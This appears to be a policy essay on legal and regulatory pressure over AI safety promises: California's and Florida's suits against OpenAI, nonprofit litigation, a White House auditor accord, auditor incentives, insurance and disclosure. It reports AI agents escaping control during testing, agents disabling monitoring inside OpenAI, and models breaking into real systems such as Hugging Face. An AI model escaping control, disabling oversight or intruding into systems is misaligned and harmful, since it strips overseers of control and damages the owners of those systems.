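California Attorney General Bonta's central claim in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Florida's attorney general had also accused OpenAI of deception in June, in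 a lawsuit that his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes as the first such case by a state. These cases could make OpenAI's safety promises very expensive for the company.

These are still allegations. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the California suit singles out the company over a problem that every major developer has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

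California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California v. OpenAI*, a blog post by the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau. At that rate, it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. But if a court counted each of a million misled users as a separate violation, the total could reach $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could matter more than the penalties because it would remove the gain from the breach.

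### Warnings as evidence

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings to argue that their work is intolerably dangerous. Dario Amodei had put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper had discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

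Such statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the dangers, which would make it hard for them to call a later disaster unforeseeable. They are weaker evidence that any particular practice is unlawful. Amodei's 25 per cent is an opinion about the future of AI in general, not an estimate of the risk from Anthropic's models. Musk made the demon remark in 2014, long before he founded xAI. The suit is also too new to show whether a court will accept the argument.

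The nonprofits sued Meta as well as the companies that gave the strongest warnings, although the words they quote from Mark Zuckerberg are much milder. Saying little would therefore not have kept a company out of court, but it would have given the plaintiffs less to quote.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House accord that the six companies signed in September 2026 contained no dates. On 3 December, their representatives met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company agreed to form an internal team by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, and to hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors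 to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord is not legally binding, and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation. For now, each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. It is unclear whether the results will be public. If they aren't, the audits may help directors and perhaps officials, but customers and recruits will learn only that an audit took place.

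The deadline is easy to check, since anyone can ask the six companies in January who their auditors are. The quality of the audits will depend on what the auditors may inspect, which standard they apply and whether they can publish their findings. SB 53 helps a little because a large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, and a materially misleading answer could bring a penalty. The law does not require an audit.

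#### The client pays

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Suppose an auditor has three AI clients, each worth $25 million in future fees. If it reports a serious failing at one of them, it has a 60 per cent chance of losing that client, an expected loss of $15 million. If it stays silent, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing all three clients because the failing comes out anyway, an expected loss of $7.5 million, or half as much.

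If insiders and journalists raised the chance of discovery to 30 per cent, silence would cost the auditor $22.5 million, and it would do better to be honest. Reputation can therefore keep an auditor honest only if other people can discover what it missed. A more direct remedy would be for the companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Auditors would then have much less reason to hide a failing, because reporting it could not lose them a client.

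Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that companies in most industries pay their own financial auditors, and that few people understand these models well enough to audit them. They are right about the shortage. Ziosi's report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they make it harder to find auditors with no past or future tie to the companies.

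### Buyers, insurers and investors

There is little evidence that any buyer, insurer or fund bases its decisions on AI safety ratings. Some may do so privately, since purchasing questionnaires and insurers' files are usually confidential. The closest evidence is that several companies joined the Foundation Model Transparency Index because of customer interest. The Pentagon, a large buyer whose choices are public, clearly did not follow the AI Safety Index.

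If a government bought only from companies with a C or better in the July 2026 index, it could choose only Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Meta, with a D+, would have a strong financial reason to improve. But such a rule would give seven volunteers a lot of power over public money, and a rejected company could fairly object that the volunteers' individual grades are confidential. A narrower requirement would be easier to defend. For example, a bank that wants an AI agent to read its email would learn more from the agent's results on prompt injection than from the developer's overall grade.

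Insurance could make a poor safety record expensive before anything goes wrong. If a bad grade raised the premium on $500 million of cover from 1 to 3 per cent, the company would pay an extra $10 million a year. An insurer would charge the higher premium only if it thought grades predicted claims, and it would need years of claims data to check whether they do.

The worst risks may be impossible to insure. As Irreplaceable Education Fund notes, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that pays out at most $500 million also has no reason to charge for harm beyond that amount. Insurance is therefore better suited to moderate and fairly frequent losses, such as data breaches, than to the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address.

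### Less candour and vaguer promises

Legal risk may make companies less frank. Boone reports that Bonta's case cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise against publishing anything similar. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI may already be disclosing as little as it can to officials.

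SB 53 limits this problem by making some disclosures compulsory. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Voluntary research on a model's failings has no comparable legal backing, although it may be what other developers most need to read. Legislators could encourage it by reducing penalties for problems that a company reports promptly and in full, but a careless company could then escape serious penalties by reporting its failures.

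Companies may also challenge compulsory disclosure in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

OpenAI's best defence in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was that its own wording was unclear, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to each of the ten subjects, but a loose paragraph on each might be enough. According to Ziosi, one of the choices California still has to make is how detailed frameworks should be. Until the state sets a minimum, scorecards such as SaferAI's can put some pressure on companies to be specific by marking down vague wording.

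### The same powers in unfriendly hands

Officials who can punish companies for broken promises can also use that power against critics. The administration that blacklisted Anthropic, partly over its public statements, will receive the companies' assurances under the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, a company also has little basis for appeal if the task force treats it unfairly. Under SB 53, only one elected official can seek penalties, and that official could pursue an unpopular company while sparing a favoured one.

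OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out is a mild version of this worry. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. But the attack on Hugging Face is the best-known case, and political hostility doesn't explain the suit well, since Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI five months before California's Democratic attorney general did.

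Courts are the main protection, because they make officials prove their claims, though Anthropic's two cases had opposite results. Having several states enforce similar laws also helps, since no single official can then protect a friend or ruin a critic. But federal law overrides SB 53, and so do the terms of a federal contract where the two strictly conflict. Washington could therefore exempt a company it favours from part of California's scrutiny.
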